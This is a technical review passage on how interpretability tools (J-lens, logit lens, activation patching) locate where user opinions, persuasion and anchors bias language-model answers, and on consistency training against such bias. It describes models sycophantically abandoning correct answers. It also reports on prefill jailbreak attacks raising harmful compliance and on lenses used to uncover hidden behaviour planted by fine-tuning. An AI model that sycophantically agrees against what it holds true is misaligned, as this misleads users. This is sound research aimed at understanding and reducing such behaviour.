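The mathematics gives another reason for caution in early layers. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, treat the J-lens as a linear approximation of everything the remaining layers do. If activations followed a Gaussian distribution, the average Jacobian would equal the slope of the best linear fit:

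$$\mathbb{E}[J] = \mathrm{Cov}(y,h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

Here $h$ is the vector at the layer and $y$ is the average of the final vectors from that position on. Real activations are not Gaussian, and the remaining layers are not linear. In Qwen3-8B, the errors from both sources were largest in the early layers and shrank toward the output. The J-lens is therefore least accurate in the early layers, where the logit lens also needs the most correction.

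The lens can also favour particular tokens. Petrowitsch and colleagues used lenses to look for hidden behaviour that fine-tuning had planted in a model, and found that the J-lens raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers. A refined version, the J++-lens, averages the Jacobians separately for eight groups of similar activations, then weights the groups by how well they reveal known intermediate steps. It improved their search through weight differences in all 12 settings, but it also makes the reading depend on the labelled tasks used to set the weights.

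### Agents that give in to a majority

*Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) compares the J-lens and the logit lens on models that change a correct answer under pressure. Each question depends on an intermediate fact. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, the model must first identify the country. The model answers alone, then answers again after three scripted agents all give the same wrong answer. The intermediate entity, which Ni and Zou call the bridge, generally does not appear in the conversation, so its presence in the activations is unlikely to come from copying the text.

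Ni and Zou took readings where the second answer begins. They computed how often the bridge was among the 100 highest-scoring tokens and subtracted the same figure for an unrelated entity. For models that gave in, the differences were:

| Model | Gave in | J-lens | Logit lens | J-lens, own first answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
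| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

In the last column, the model could not see its first answer when it gave in, so it must have worked out the bridge again from the question. Three of the four models still held the basis of the correct answer in the main experiment, and all four did when their first answer was hidden. A logit lens reading with the same cut-off would have suggested that this basis was almost gone.

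The difference between the lenses is less clear than the table suggests. For Qwen3.6-27B and Llama, Ni and Zou chose the layers partly because the J-lens had done better there on separate development questions. Gemma is a fairer test because they chose its layers without looking at the logit lens. The two lenses gave similar results (0.61 and 0.54) when Gemma kept its answer under pressure, and differed widely only when it changed its answer.

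The cut-off at 100 tokens matters as well. When Ni and Zou compared ranks directly, the logit lens also placed the bridge above the unrelated entity, about as clearly as the J-lens in Qwen3.6-27B and slightly more clearly in Gemma, but the bridge's rank was below the cut-off. A continuous measure with a matched comparison, such as the cue effect, can pick up a preference that a list of top tokens misses.

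Ni and Zou's earlier attempt to read the model's original letter at the answer position bears more directly on answer letters. As a check, a coordinator told the model which letter to report, whatever its own answer was. The readout ranked the model's own letter first in 0 of 1,000 cases. Either the readout misses a letter that the model still holds, or a model told what to say doesn't work out its own letter at all. In both cases, a low score for D after a user suggests B doesn't show that the model worked out D and then abandoned it, which weakens claims that an opinion "overrides" or "erases" the correct answer.

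The bridge has the same limitation. When the coordinator dictated the wrong answer, the J-lens score for the bridge was 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and at most 0.04 in the other three models, compared with 0.48 to 0.79 in those three when they first answered alone. Finding the bridge is therefore informative, but failing to find it is not evidence that the model has abandoned it. Finding the bridge also doesn't show that the bridge still influences the answer. Adding its J-lens direction restored the original answer in up to 41% of cases in Qwen3.5-4B and 19% in Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% for an unrelated entity's direction, but had no effect in Gemma or Llama.

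### What agreement between readouts can establish

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, offer evidence in favour of the logit lens. They study when models settle on an answer during written reasoning. They count a model as committed if, at the end of a reasoning step, the lens gives the correct answer a probability above 0.3. They checked this against Patchscopes, which copies an activation into a separate prompt and lets the model describe its content. Over 8,864 steps from three models, the two methods agreed 75.6% of the time at middle layers and 74.7% at the final layer.

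In almost all the disagreements, Patchscopes found a commitment that the lens missed. At middle layers, this happened on 24.4% of steps, and the reverse never happened. Li and colleagues conclude that the lens is conservative. The figures fit that conclusion, but they would also fit a lens that never detected a commitment at middle layers, since it would still agree with Patchscopes wherever Patchscopes found none. Ruling this out would require knowing how often both methods found a commitment.

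The final layer helps to explain the gap. The lens output there is the model's own next-token distribution, so the lens can't be decoding the vector wrongly. Patchscopes still found the answer on nearly a quarter of steps where the lens didn't. This is probably because the next token after a reasoning step usually begins another sentence, and Patchscopes can bring out an answer that the model isn't about to write. The two methods might agree more often at a true answer position.

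Li and colleagues also trained tuned lenses on 30 examples and found that these gave the same verdict as the logit lens on 99.2% to 100% of steps, across four combinations of model and test. But high agreement on a yes-or-no verdict is easy to reach when one verdict is rare. Two methods that each reported a commitment on 0.4% of steps, and never on the same step, would also agree 99.2% of the time. Comparing the logit gaps themselves would be a stricter test.

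A further experiment by Li and colleagues tests whether the unembedding directions matter before the last layer. They reduced the component $h\cdot d$ of the vector along the answer's unembedding direction $d$:

$$\tilde h = h - \alpha\,(h\cdot d)\,d$$

In a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, doing this halfway through the network switched 8 of 20 maths answers between correct and incorrect. This suggests that later layers can already respond to the answer's final direction at that depth. The size of the effect is harder to judge, because Li and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ up to 10 and reported the one with the largest effect. Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the component, but setting $\alpha = 10$ reverses it and makes it nine times as large. Some of the altered models only repeated fragments of the answer.

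When two lenses agree in the middle layers, the result probably doesn't depend on one lens's token bias or choice of coordinates. Agreement in the last few layers is much weaker evidence, since every reasonable lens must approach the model's output there. All three lenses also start from the same vector and use the same unembedding, so they can miss the same things. Gurnee and colleagues found that a concept's J-lens directions accounted for only about 6% to 7% of the variance in its representation. In their experiments, a model could use the number of characters in a line to decide where to break it without that number appearing in the J-lens reading. A user's opinion could likewise influence an answer through information that none of the lenses shows.

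### Differences between models and the role of the last layer

A check of the lens in one model doesn't transfer to another. In both Qwen models that Ni and Zou tested, the bridge appeared in the J-lens many layers before it appeared in the logit lens. In Gemma, it appeared in both lenses at about the same depth, close to the output. In Llama, it appeared in the J-lens from about layer 17 of 32 when the other agents agreed with the model, but hardly at all before the last layers when the model gave in with its first answer in view.

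Li and colleagues found equally large differences in how much the correct answer's probability grows between the first and last layers they read. It grew by a factor of 8 to 125 in Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the test, and 516 to 2,466 in Qwen3.5-9B. In the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the factor was 65,600 on one maths test and below 1 on a test of general knowledge. These prompts contained no deliberate cue. The factors are also a poor measure of how strong the late layers are, because the starting probabilities are tiny. For example, a final probability of 0.6 is 60,000 times a starting probability of 0.00001 but only 600 times a starting probability of 0.001.

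Before interpreting a bias curve, a researcher should check which layers the lens works at in that model, which needs only questions without a cue. If the correct option moves from D to B and the logit gap at layer 15 doesn't move with it, the lens can't detect even an ordinary answer there, so a missing cue effect at layer 15 isn't evidence that the cue has no effect at that layer.

The last layer needs separate treatment. Gurnee and colleagues usually compute their Jacobians only up to the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes added meaningless tokens to the readings. They suggest that the last layer specialises in calibration, adjusting the model's confidence in its prediction to match how often it is right. They did not test this explanation, but it fits Stolfo and colleagues' finding that some last-layer neurons change a model's confidence through the normalisation.

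Such an adjustment can look like growing bias, as can any late layer that widens existing leads. If the last layer multiplies every gap by 1.5, a gap of −2 on the plain prompt becomes −3, and a gap of +1 on the cued prompt becomes +1.5. The cue effect rises from 3 to 4.5, although neither answer changes. If the layer multiplied the gaps by 0.5, the cue effect would halve, and a researcher could mistake this for suppression of the bias.

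### Which errors survive a paired comparison

Subtracting the plain prompt's gap removes some of these errors and leaves others in place. Let $m$ be the model's actual preference for B over D, and let $\kappa_\ell$ be the share of it that lies along the unembedding directions at layer $\ell$. The lens also adds a token bias $\beta_\ell$, which is the same on every prompt:

$$g_\ell = \kappa_\ell\, m + \beta_\ell, \qquad e_\ell = \kappa_\ell\,(m^{\text{cued}} - m^{\text{plain}})$$

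The token bias cancels out in the cue effect, but $\kappa_\ell$ does not. In the following invented example, the model's preference reaches its final value by layer 10. That value is −4 on the plain prompt, +3 on the cued prompt, and +4 when the labels are swapped so that B is correct.

| Layer | 10 | 18 | 26 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share along the unembedding, $\kappa$ | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 |
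| Token bias toward B, $\beta$ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Plain gap | 1.6 | −1.0 | −0.2 | −4 |
| Cued gap | 2.3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 3 |
| Cue effect | 0.7 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 7 |
| Effect of swapping the labels | 0.8 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 8 |

Because of the token bias, B leads at layer 10 even on the plain prompt, so an onset layer, a rank or a list of top tokens taken from a single run would be wrong there. The cue effect avoids this error because it is a difference between two prompts. The subtraction also removes both the tuned lens's constant vector and the constant that the J-lens leaves out of its linear approximation, along with most of the distortion from an input token that both prompts share.

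The cancellation is only approximate because the normalisation divides by the size of the whole vector. If a constant contributes 20 to the gap before normalisation, and the vector's root mean square is 10 on the plain prompt and 8 on the cued one, the constant adds 2 to one gap and 2.5 to the other. The remaining 0.5 would look like a small effect of the cue.

Subtraction doesn't remove representational drift, which can produce false late growth. In the table, the cue effect grows tenfold between layers 10 and 32 only because more of the preference becomes visible to the lens. The early bias is almost invisible at layer 10 for the same reason. The cue effect also falls from 3.5 to 2.1 before it recovers, and a literal reading of the curve would count the recovery as re-amplification. Subtraction also doesn't remove a confidence adjustment in the last layer, which has the same effect as a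 change in $\kappa_\ell$.

Other lenses can mislead in different ways. If a tuned lens anticipates what later layers will compute, it can show a bias too early and hide a real drop in it. With the J-lens, merely mentioning the cued answer may raise its score. Gurnee and colleagues found that mentioning a concept could make it appear in the lens's output almost as strongly as asking the model to think about it. A useful control is therefore a prompt that mentions the cued answer without recommending it.

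Dividing the cue effect by the effect of swapping the labels corrects for drift better. In the table, the result is 0.875 at every layer, which correctly shows that the cue's influence stays constant relative to that of an ordinary answer. This works only if the model stores the suggested answer in the same way as an answer it computes itself. It may instead store the user's choice of B in separate directions and convert it into a preference for the letter only much later. The ratio would then rise across layers, just as it would if the later layers strengthened the bias. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to change the vector at an early layer and see whether the answer changes.

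## What interventions show about where the bias enters

Chen and colleagues ran this kind of test on Llama-3.1-8B and found that patching begins to shift the answer about five layers before the lens shows it. They ran further experiments to find out why. They number the layers from 0 to 31, like the other studies of individual heads in this section.

### Patching the answer position layer by layer

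The study's logit lens analysis applies a softmax over the four option letters, so each letter's probability starts near 0.25. It stays there through layer 16 on both the plain and the cued prompt. From layer 17 on, the probability rises sharply for the correct letter on the plain prompt and for the suggested letter on the cued one.

For the patching part, Chen and colleagues copied the plain run's vector at the answer position into the cued run, one layer at a time, and measured how far the output moved back toward the plain answer. Written with the logit gap at the output, their measure is:

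$$R_\ell = \frac{g^{\text{cued}} - g^{\text{patched}}_\ell}{g^{\text{cued}} - g^{\text{plain}}}$$

The denominator is the cue effect at the last layer, so $R_\ell$ is the share of that effect the patch removes. If the gap is −4 on the plain prompt and +3 on the cued prompt, a patch that brings it to −0.5 removes half of the effect. The model answers D again once the share exceeds 3/7, or about 0.43.

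The share starts to rise around layer 12. This result alone doesn't show whether the plain vector restores D by erasing a trace of the opinion or by bringing in an answer the model had already computed on the plain prompt. The label-swapped question, in which B is correct and there is no opinion, distinguishes the two. If the plain vector at layer 12 contained a usable D, patching it into the label-swapped run would shift the answer from B toward D. In that run, the patch has almost no effect up to layer 16, and its effect jumps at layer 17. The plain vector therefore contains no usable answer at layers 12 to 16, so the recovery in the cued run must come from erasing a trace of the opinion.

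The control also suggests that the lens is flat before layer 17 because the answer isn't there yet, not because the lens can't read it. Patching, which doesn't use the unembedding at the layer under test, also finds no answer that affects the output before layer 17. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the label-swap patch starts to work after layers 17 and 27, respectively. In all three models, the lens first gives the correct letter a probability above 0.4 exactly one layer after the patch starts to work. The lens is therefore a good guide to where the answer appears, but it doesn't show where the opinion arrives.

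Chen and colleagues call the earlier step opinion registration and the later one answer retrieval. On the plain prompt, retrieval moves information from the correct option's token to the answer position. On the cued prompt, the registered opinion redirects retrieval to the wrong option.

### Heads that carry the opinion

Chen and colleagues then patched one attention head at a time, replacing only its output at the answer position, and compared each head's effect in the cued and label-swapped runs. Among heads from layer 17 on, the two effects correlate at 0.85. These heads carry the letter B whether a user suggested it or it is correct, so they seem to do general answer retrieval. Among heads up to layer 16, the correlation is only 0.26, and some of them, the opinion heads, matter only when the prompt contains an opinion.

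Results from probes on the heads' outputs fit this division. On cued prompts, the probes can decode the suggested answer from the opinion heads, but they decode the correct answer poorly. On plain prompts, they can decode neither answer from these heads. The retrieval heads encode whichever answer the model is about to give.

The opinion heads account for most of the flips. Before patching, the model gives the suggested answer to every question in the sample. Patching the four strongest opinion heads reduces this to 13.5%. The signal is spread across more heads in the other two models, where the suggested answer remains after patching ten heads on 18.6% of questions in Mistral and 23.0% in Gemma.

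Ablation is a less selective test because it sets a head's output to zero, including whatever the head does on a plain prompt. Ablating a single opinion head in Llama raised accuracy on cued prompts by up to 44 percentage points and lowered accuracy on plain prompts by at most 6. Ablating the best single head raised accuracy by 16 points in Mistral and 18 in Gemma.

The lens can't read what these heads write, which could be the suggested answer itself in an unfamiliar format or a reference, roughly "the option the user named", that later layers have to look up. Chen and colleagues tested this with free-form trivia questions by moving a head's output from one question to an unrelated one. Suppose the user wrongly suggested Lyon in the first question and Mozart in the second. If the head's output contains Lyon, the patch should make Lyon more likely as an answer to the second question. A reference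 would not have this effect, because Lyon doesn't appear in the second prompt. Patching retrieval heads substantially raised the probability of the first question's suggested answer, and patching opinion heads had about a fifth of that effect. The opinion heads therefore seem to carry mostly a reference and some of the answer itself.

This also limits what a tuned or Jacobian lens could do. A reference becomes B only when a later head uses it to look up a particular option in a particular prompt, and a correction computed from ordinary text is unlikely to capture that step.

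Both groups of heads already exist in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. When Chen and colleagues gave the base and assistant-trained versions a bare statement of the wrong answer, the ten strongest retrieval heads had almost the same average effect in both (0.117 and 0.118). The ten strongest early heads of the trained model averaged 0.116, while the same heads averaged 0.051 in the base model. Picking the heads that are strongest after training exaggerates this difference. A regression over all early heads gives a smaller increase, with a slope of 1.33, compared with 1.01 for the late heads. If training amplified the bias in this model, it seems to have done so mainly in the early heads, before the lens shows anything.

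### Which cues and answers use the same heads

To check whether the opinion heads depend on the wording of the prompt, Chen and colleagues repeated the head-by-head patching with other formats and compared the early heads' effects with the original ones:

| Format | Correlation with the original | Shared heads among the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form trivia answers | 0.85 | 8 |
| User rejects the first answer and names another | 0.73 | 8 |
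| Opinion describes the option without naming it | 0.86 | 8 |
| Pushback that names no option | 0.27 | 4 |

The result for descriptions makes simple copying of a letter or word an unlikely explanation. None of the ten opinion heads qualifies as an induction head either.

Some heads push slightly against an answer the user suggests, but push toward a changed answer when the user only asks "Are you sure?". Several of these heads encode the original, correct answer in the second round, and Chen and colleagues conclude that they suppress it. The patching supports this, since undoing these heads' second-round output favors the correct answer. But the model's first answer is already in the conversation by then, so the probe may partly detect information carried over from that answer.

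Gupta and colleagues, in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, pooled answer flips caused by stated opinions, fake earlier answers, distractor facts and wrongly labelled examples. They patched each head at the answer position and ranked the heads by how many flips this reversed. Patching the top eight together reversed 92% of test flips in Llama-3.1-8B, 85% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 69% in Gemma-2-9B, though a fifth of the Llama test flips had also been used to select the heads. Patching random sets of eight reversed at most 8%. When one cue type was left out of the selection, patching the chosen heads still reversed 60% to 98% of that type's flips in the two models tested. The effect was more diffuse in Qwen-2.5-14B, where patching the top eight heads reversed 44%. That was the largest model in which they searched for heads, although the paper covers models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters.

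The two studies disagree about how well the heads' effects transfer to free-form answers. Gupta and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to find a set of heads, then patched those heads on trivia questions with a stated belief. This reversed 15.6% of flips in Gemma-2-2b and 7.1% in Llama, where the best random set reversed 5.4%. Chen and colleagues' correlation of 0.85 suggests much better transfer, but it shows only that the heads rank in a similar order. It would be just as high if every head had a tenth of its original effect. Gupta and colleagues' set also includes late heads, which may be specialised in option letters. The evidence therefore better supports the claim that the same early heads respond to an opinion in both formats than the claim that they explain free-form sycophancy.

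They also disagree about the effect of ablating single heads. In four of five models, Gupta and colleagues found that ablating the best of 40 to 50 candidate heads reduced the bias by at most one percentage point more than ablating a random head. They replaced the head's output with its average, whereas Chen and colleagues replaced it with zero, which disturbs the model more. The questions and candidate heads also differed, so it isn't clear which difference explains the disagreement.

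### When removing heads makes the bias stronger

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* describes an ablation with the opposite result. Removing a small set of heads from Gemma-2-2B raised the rate of sycophantic answers from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging factual statements barely changed (69% and 70%).

The heads differ because they were identified by different comparisons. Chen and colleagues compared a prompt with an opinion to one without, while *LLMs Know They're Wrong* compares prompts with a wrong opinion to prompts with a correct one. The second comparison finds heads that respond to the opinion being false. It can't find a head that only registers which option the user named, because that head would behave alike in both kinds of prompt. The study also ranked heads by how strongly they distinguish true from false statements when no user is involved, and across twelve models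 40% to 87% of the top heads were the same in both rankings.

The two results are compatible because some heads bring in the user's opinion and others carry an objection to it. Removing the opinion reduces agreement, and removing the objection increases it. A rising score for B in a lens reading can therefore come from a weakening objection as well as from growing support for B.

The study includes a logit lens measurement that may show such weakening. In Gemma-2-2B, the difference between trials where the model resisted and trials where it gave in peaked in the middle layers, where it exceeded its final size by 127%. This excess was smaller in larger models and zero in Llama-3.1-70B. The two kinds of trial differ in more than the objection, so connecting the decline to the heads would require a patch at the peak.

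### Signals stored at other tokens

All the patches so far act on the answer position, but a cue can also change the vectors at other tokens. Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) describe such a case in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*. They placed a persuasive passage for a wrong option before the answer choices, and used a neutral sentence instead in the comparison prompt. Then they replaced the output of each head and each MLP with its output from the comparison run. Hardly any component mattered. In Llama-3, the predecessor of Llama-3.1, head 24 in layer 17 had by far the largest effect.

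This head copies information from the option it attends to. Sun and colleagues took the average vector at each option's token and passed it through the head's fixed output weights. The result had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with what the head writes when the model chooses that option. To change the answer, the passage therefore only has to change which option the head attends to. Sun and colleagues trace the head's attention to a single direction in the vectors at the option tokens. Shallower heads write along that direction after attending to keywords in the passage.

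An attention head attends most to the earlier positions whose keys best match the query from its own position. In Sun and colleagues' account, persuasion changes the keys at the options. In Chen and colleagues' account, the opinion reaches the answer position first, so it probably changes the query. Either way, the head attends to the wrong option, and a lens reading would show B rising at the same layer. Head 24 of layer 17 is also the strongest of Gupta and colleagues' "writer" heads in Llama-3.1, which pass on the effect of a cue without attending mainly to the cued letter, so the same late head contributes to biases that start in different places.

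The order of the prompt limits where bias can enter. A token can attend only to earlier tokens, so a passage before the options can affect the model's representations of them, but an opinion stated after them cannot.

In studies of anchoring, where an irrelevant number pulls an estimate toward itself, the reported depth of the bias depends heavily on which token is examined. In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B whether a quantity was higher or lower than some value, then asked for the quantity. They also used questions preceded by an unrelated number. Restoring activations at the anchor tokens, or at "higher" and "lower", had an effect only before the middle layers, and they conclude that anchoring is shallow.

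If patching the number's position matters mainly in early layers, that doesn't show that anchoring reaches the answer position early. Once a head has copied the number's influence to another token, the vector at the number itself no longer matters, so its importance has to fade with depth. Patching the number shows when the information leaves, while patching the answer position shows when it has arrived, so anchoring could be early by the first test and late by the second. The sample is also very small, with only ten questions, all taken from those on which the model was clearly anchored.

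Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, tested whether the location where the bias enters is stable. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple choice with nine options and added a sentence about a slot machine that stopped on a high or low number. The control prompt replaced the number with a string of Xs of the same token length. They measured the logit of the correct option minus that of the anchor option, which is the logit gap with its sign reversed.

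The model has too many connections between components to patch each one, so Owusu and colleagues used gradients to estimate the effects of patching. They checked the estimates by keeping the highest-ranked connections at their control values while everything else took its values from the anchored run. Small sets of connections recovered most of the difference between the two prompts.

Within a model, the connections that matter are at the same depth for high and low anchors, with correlations above 0.99 between their layer profiles. The depth differs between model families. These connections start in the earlier layers of Llama-3.1-8B, with a sharp drop after the middle, and in the middle to late layers of Qwen2.5-7B. Logit lens readings for user opinions also show the change earlier in Llama than in Qwen, but the two methods don't measure the same event, because Owusu and colleagues assign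 each connection to the layer where it starts.

The exact connections vary more between model versions than the layers do. For low anchors, the top 5% of connections in base Qwen recovered 92% of the difference. When Owusu and colleagues instead used the top 5% from the instruction-tuned version, they recovered 29%. A circuit found in one version of a model can therefore fail in another, even if the layer profile looks the same.

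### From a rising score to a cause

It is tempting to read a curve in which B takes off at layer 17 as evidence that layer 17 causes the bias. At least three mechanisms produce that curve:

- Late layers add the bias. Heads from layer 17 on attend to the user's opinion directly and write in favour of B.
- Late layers translate an earlier signal. The opinion is already at the answer position, and the late layers turn it into a score for B, if necessary by looking up the option it refers to.
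- Late layers copy from a biased source. The cue has changed the option tokens, and late heads bring the result to the answer position.

Three changes to the cued run can separate the possible mechanisms, which the lens can't do because it reads only the answer position and only along the directions of the answer tokens. The table shows the expected result of each change, assuming that a single mechanism causes the whole bias and that the researcher intervenes just before B starts to rise.

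| Change to the cued run | Late layers add | Late layers translate | Late layers copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the plain vector at the answer position | B stays | D returns | B stays |
| Block attention from the answer position to the cue from there on | D returns | B stays | B stays |
| Put plain vectors at the option tokens from there on | B stays | B stays | D returns |

Joswin and colleagues copied the vector from the cued run into the plain run at the layer where the hinted letter had taken the lead, and most answers flipped. By that layer, the vector already contains the hinted letter in readable form, so the flips don't show which mechanism put it there. Wang and colleagues patched at the last layer, where this problem is greatest.

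For opinions in Llama-3.1-8B, the evidence favours translation. When Chen and colleagues patch four early heads, the opinion stays in the prompt, where every head from layer 17 on can still attend to it. Yet the model then gives the suggested answer on only 13.5% of questions. Direct reading by the late layers is therefore rarely enough to flip an answer by itself, though it may add to a signal that arrived earlier.

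Gupta and colleagues found similar evidence for cases where a user challenges the model's first answer. They blocked attention to the challenge, and to a scripted reply that followed it, only in layers 10 to 15 of Llama. The share of correct answers that the model gave up fell from 37% to zero, even though layers 16 to 31 could still attend to the challenge. Blocking attention in other bands of six layers, chosen at random, left the share at 36%. Part of this effect comes from the scripted reply, which named another option in about 40% of cases.

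In another test, they replaced the attention output of one layer at a time, at the answer position, with its value from the plain run. The most effective layer was 17 in Llama-3.1-8B and 28 in Gemma-2-9B, the same layers where the lens shows the answer emerging in Chen and colleagues' data. Even together, these two results don't show that the bias starts at those layers, though that would be a reasonable conclusion from them alone. An intervention works anywhere along the route that a signal takes, and nearly all of the route to the output passes through retrieval.

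Persuasive passages fit the third mechanism, if Sun and colleagues are right about the option tokens. GPT-J with wrongly labelled examples is still the best candidate for the first mechanism. Halawi and colleagues removed heads after layer 16, some of which attend directly to the wrong labels, and recovered part of the lost accuracy. They didn't patch the answer position before that layer, so an earlier signal could also have contributed. Late growth in the cue effect may therefore have different causes for different cues, even when the curves look the same.

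### What patching leaves open

The opinion may reach the answer position before the layer where recovery begins. Suppose one head writes the opinion there at layer 8 and another writes it again at layer 12. Patching in the plain vector after layer 8 erases the first copy, but the second head restores it, so the patch seems to have no effect. Recovery at layer 12 therefore shows only that the opinion had arrived by then. Patching from the cued run into the plain one avoids this problem because the plain prompt contains no opinion to copy again. The earliest layer where that patch produces B is a better estimate of when a sufficient signal is present.

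A patch also transfers every difference between the two runs. Chen and colleagues' plain prompt lacks the opinion sentence, so the patched vector differs both in what the user suggested and in whether the user said anything. Sun and colleagues' neutral sentence and Owusu and colleagues' string of Xs are better matched controls. For opinions, a similar control would be a sentence of the same length that favours no option. The concern is limited here because the opinion heads encode which option the user named, but it applies to any whole-vector patch.

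When a researcher disables one component, others may also change their output and take over part of its role, so a head can look unimportant although the model normally relies on it. Sun and colleagues cite this compensation as a known problem for simple patching. The opposite error is to conclude that an answer depended on a component because changing the component can change the answer. This error occurs when many heads carry the same signal. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong*, patching the shared heads of a 70-billion-parameter model restores the original behaviour, but ablating them does not show that they are necessary, although it did in smaller models.

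For the same reason, shares from different patches don't add up to a division of responsibility. Gupta and colleagues compared two successive training checkpoints of Tulu-3-8B, an open model built on Llama-3.1-8B. Cues raised the probability of the cued option more in the later one. They ran each checkpoint with the other's attention patterns in some of its layers and measured how much of this difference moved with them:

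| Layers with exchanged attention | Share of the difference moved |
|---|---|
| 10 to 15 | 72–73% |
| 17 | 64–68% |
| 10 to 15 and 17 | 88–89% |

The first two shares sum to well over 100%, which makes sense if layer 17 mostly passes on what the middle layers changed. Neither figure measures how much of the bias a layer creates. Each of twenty random six-layer sets that excluded these layers and the main reading heads moved less than 30%. Gupta and colleagues drew those sets after an earlier control failed in Tulu because some of its random sets included layer 17.

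The route that Chen and colleagues found from early to late heads applies only to questions where an opinion flips the model's answer. For 32.8% of the questions that Llama reliably knew, at least one wrong opinion flipped its answer. On the other questions, the opinion may never reach the answer position, or it may reach that position but be outweighed by the correct answer. These two cases would need different remedies.

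Patching experiments also usually report only the final answer. When Chen and colleagues patched the four strongest opinion heads, 13.5% of the answers still followed the user. On those questions, the cue effect might have stayed large throughout, or it might have dropped after the patch and grown back in later layers. Only lens readings taken during the patched run could show whether it grew back.

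## Readings after training or steering against the cue

Re-amplification can occur only after the cue effect has fallen, so the natural place to look for it is in models that researchers have trained to ignore cues or steered away from them.

### Training a model to ignore the cue

Consistency training teaches a model to treat the cued prompt as it would the plain one. The targets come from the model itself, so nobody has to supply correct answers. If the model wrongly answers A on the plain helium question, it learns to answer A even when the user suggests B.

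The oldest version is bias-augmented consistency training (BCT). Chua and colleagues recorded the model's response to the plain prompt, then fine-tuned the model to give the same response to the cued prompt. BCT trains the model to produce the right output but doesn't constrain how the layers produce it.

Irpan and colleagues moved the target inside the model. Their activation consistency training (ACT) pulls the residual stream of the cued prompt toward that of the plain prompt. With $\theta$ for the weights in training and $\theta_0$ for the original weights, the loss is:

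$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,\ell}\left[\left\| h^{\text{cued}}_{\theta,t,\ell} - h^{\text{plain}}_{\theta_0,t,\ell} \right\|^2\right]$$

The average covers all layers $\ell$ but only the token positions $t$ in the longest suffix that both prompts share, because training became unstable when Irpan and colleagues included every position. If the user's opinion comes before the question, this suffix contains the question, the options and the answer position. If the opinion comes after the options, the suffix contains only the few tokens that follow the opinion.

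*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) added two methods, MLPCT and AttCT, that match other internal quantities. A fifth method, rate-matching consistency training (RMCT), uses reinforcement learning.

| Method | What has to match between the prompts | Where |
|---|---|---|
| BCT | Output tokens | The response |
| ACT | Residual stream, all layers | Shared text after the cue |
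| MLPCT | Activations inside the MLPs, all layers | Shared text |
| AttCT | Attention pattern of every head, all layers | Shared text |
| RMCT | How often sampled answers name the cued option | The response |

The three internal methods get no training signal from tokens that precede the cue, because those tokens can't attend to it. Gautam and colleagues found the extreme case in prefill attacks, where an attacker writes the first words of the model's reply. The whole prompt comes before the attack, so its activations are the same with and without the attack, and there is no difference for the internal losses to reduce. On Llama-3.1-8B, such attacks raised compliance with harmful requests by 52 percentage points before training, 50 after ACT and 0 after BCT.

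ACT constrains the same vectors that a lens reads at the answer position. Let $u$ again be the unembedding difference with the gains included, and suppose that the plain and cued vectors have the same root mean square $s_\ell$. Then:

$$|e_\ell| = \frac{\left|u\cdot\left(h_\ell^{\text{cued}} - h_\ell^{\text{plain}}\right)\right|}{s_\ell} \le \frac{\|u\|\,\left\|h_\ell^{\text{cued}} - h_\ell^{\text{plain}}\right\|}{s_\ell}$$

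Perfect ACT training would leave no cue effect at any layer, provided that the trained model still processes plain prompts as the original did. BCT does not limit the cue effect in the middle layers. A BCT model could let the effect rise to 3 and cancel it near the output, or keep it near zero throughout, and reach the same loss. Under both methods, a large cue effect at the last layer raises the loss, so strong regrowth should appear mainly on questions where the training has failed.

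### What the residual-stream experiments measured

Gautam and colleagues measured bias as the share of questions on which the model picks the suggested option, minus the share on which it picks that option without the suggestion. In Gemma-3-4B on MMLU, bias was 0.520 before training. It fell to 0.001 after ACT, 0.013 after AttCT and 0.039 after MLPCT, but was 0.524 after BCT.

They then compared the activations of the original Gemma-3-4B with those of its trained versions at the last prompt token. For each training method, they averaged the change in activations and added this average to the original model as a direction. They measured how far this moved the margin at the output, where the margin is the logit of the correct letter minus that of the suggested one. The layer numbers refer to where they added the direction. They don't report the margin layer by layer before and after training,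 and they don't claim that the bias grows back.

One of their experiments does remove an effect partway through the network:

1. Run the original model and record the margin.
2. Add the direction at an early site and record how it changes the residual stream at each later layer. Call the resulting change in the margin $\Delta_{\text{hook}}$.
3. Repeat the second run, but subtract the recorded change at one later layer, between 14 and 32. Call the remaining change in the margin $\Delta_{\text{block}}$.

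The share of the effect that the subtraction removes is:

$$M = \frac{\Delta_{\text{hook}} - \Delta_{\text{block}}}{\Delta_{\text{hook}}}$$

When Gautam and colleagues blocked the shift at intermediate layers, $M$ was close to 1 for all four methods over 32 prompts. They conclude that the residual stream carries the effect, but the design almost guarantees a value near 1. If the direction enters only at the last token, subtracting everything it changed restores the original vector, and the model then computes what it would have computed without the direction, so a random direction would also give 1.

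For the same reason, the experiment can't show whether a bias grows back after it is removed. The experiment removes the effect of the correction that training makes, not that of the cue. A user's opinion stays in the prompt, where later heads can read it again, but nothing in the prompt could restore the correction.

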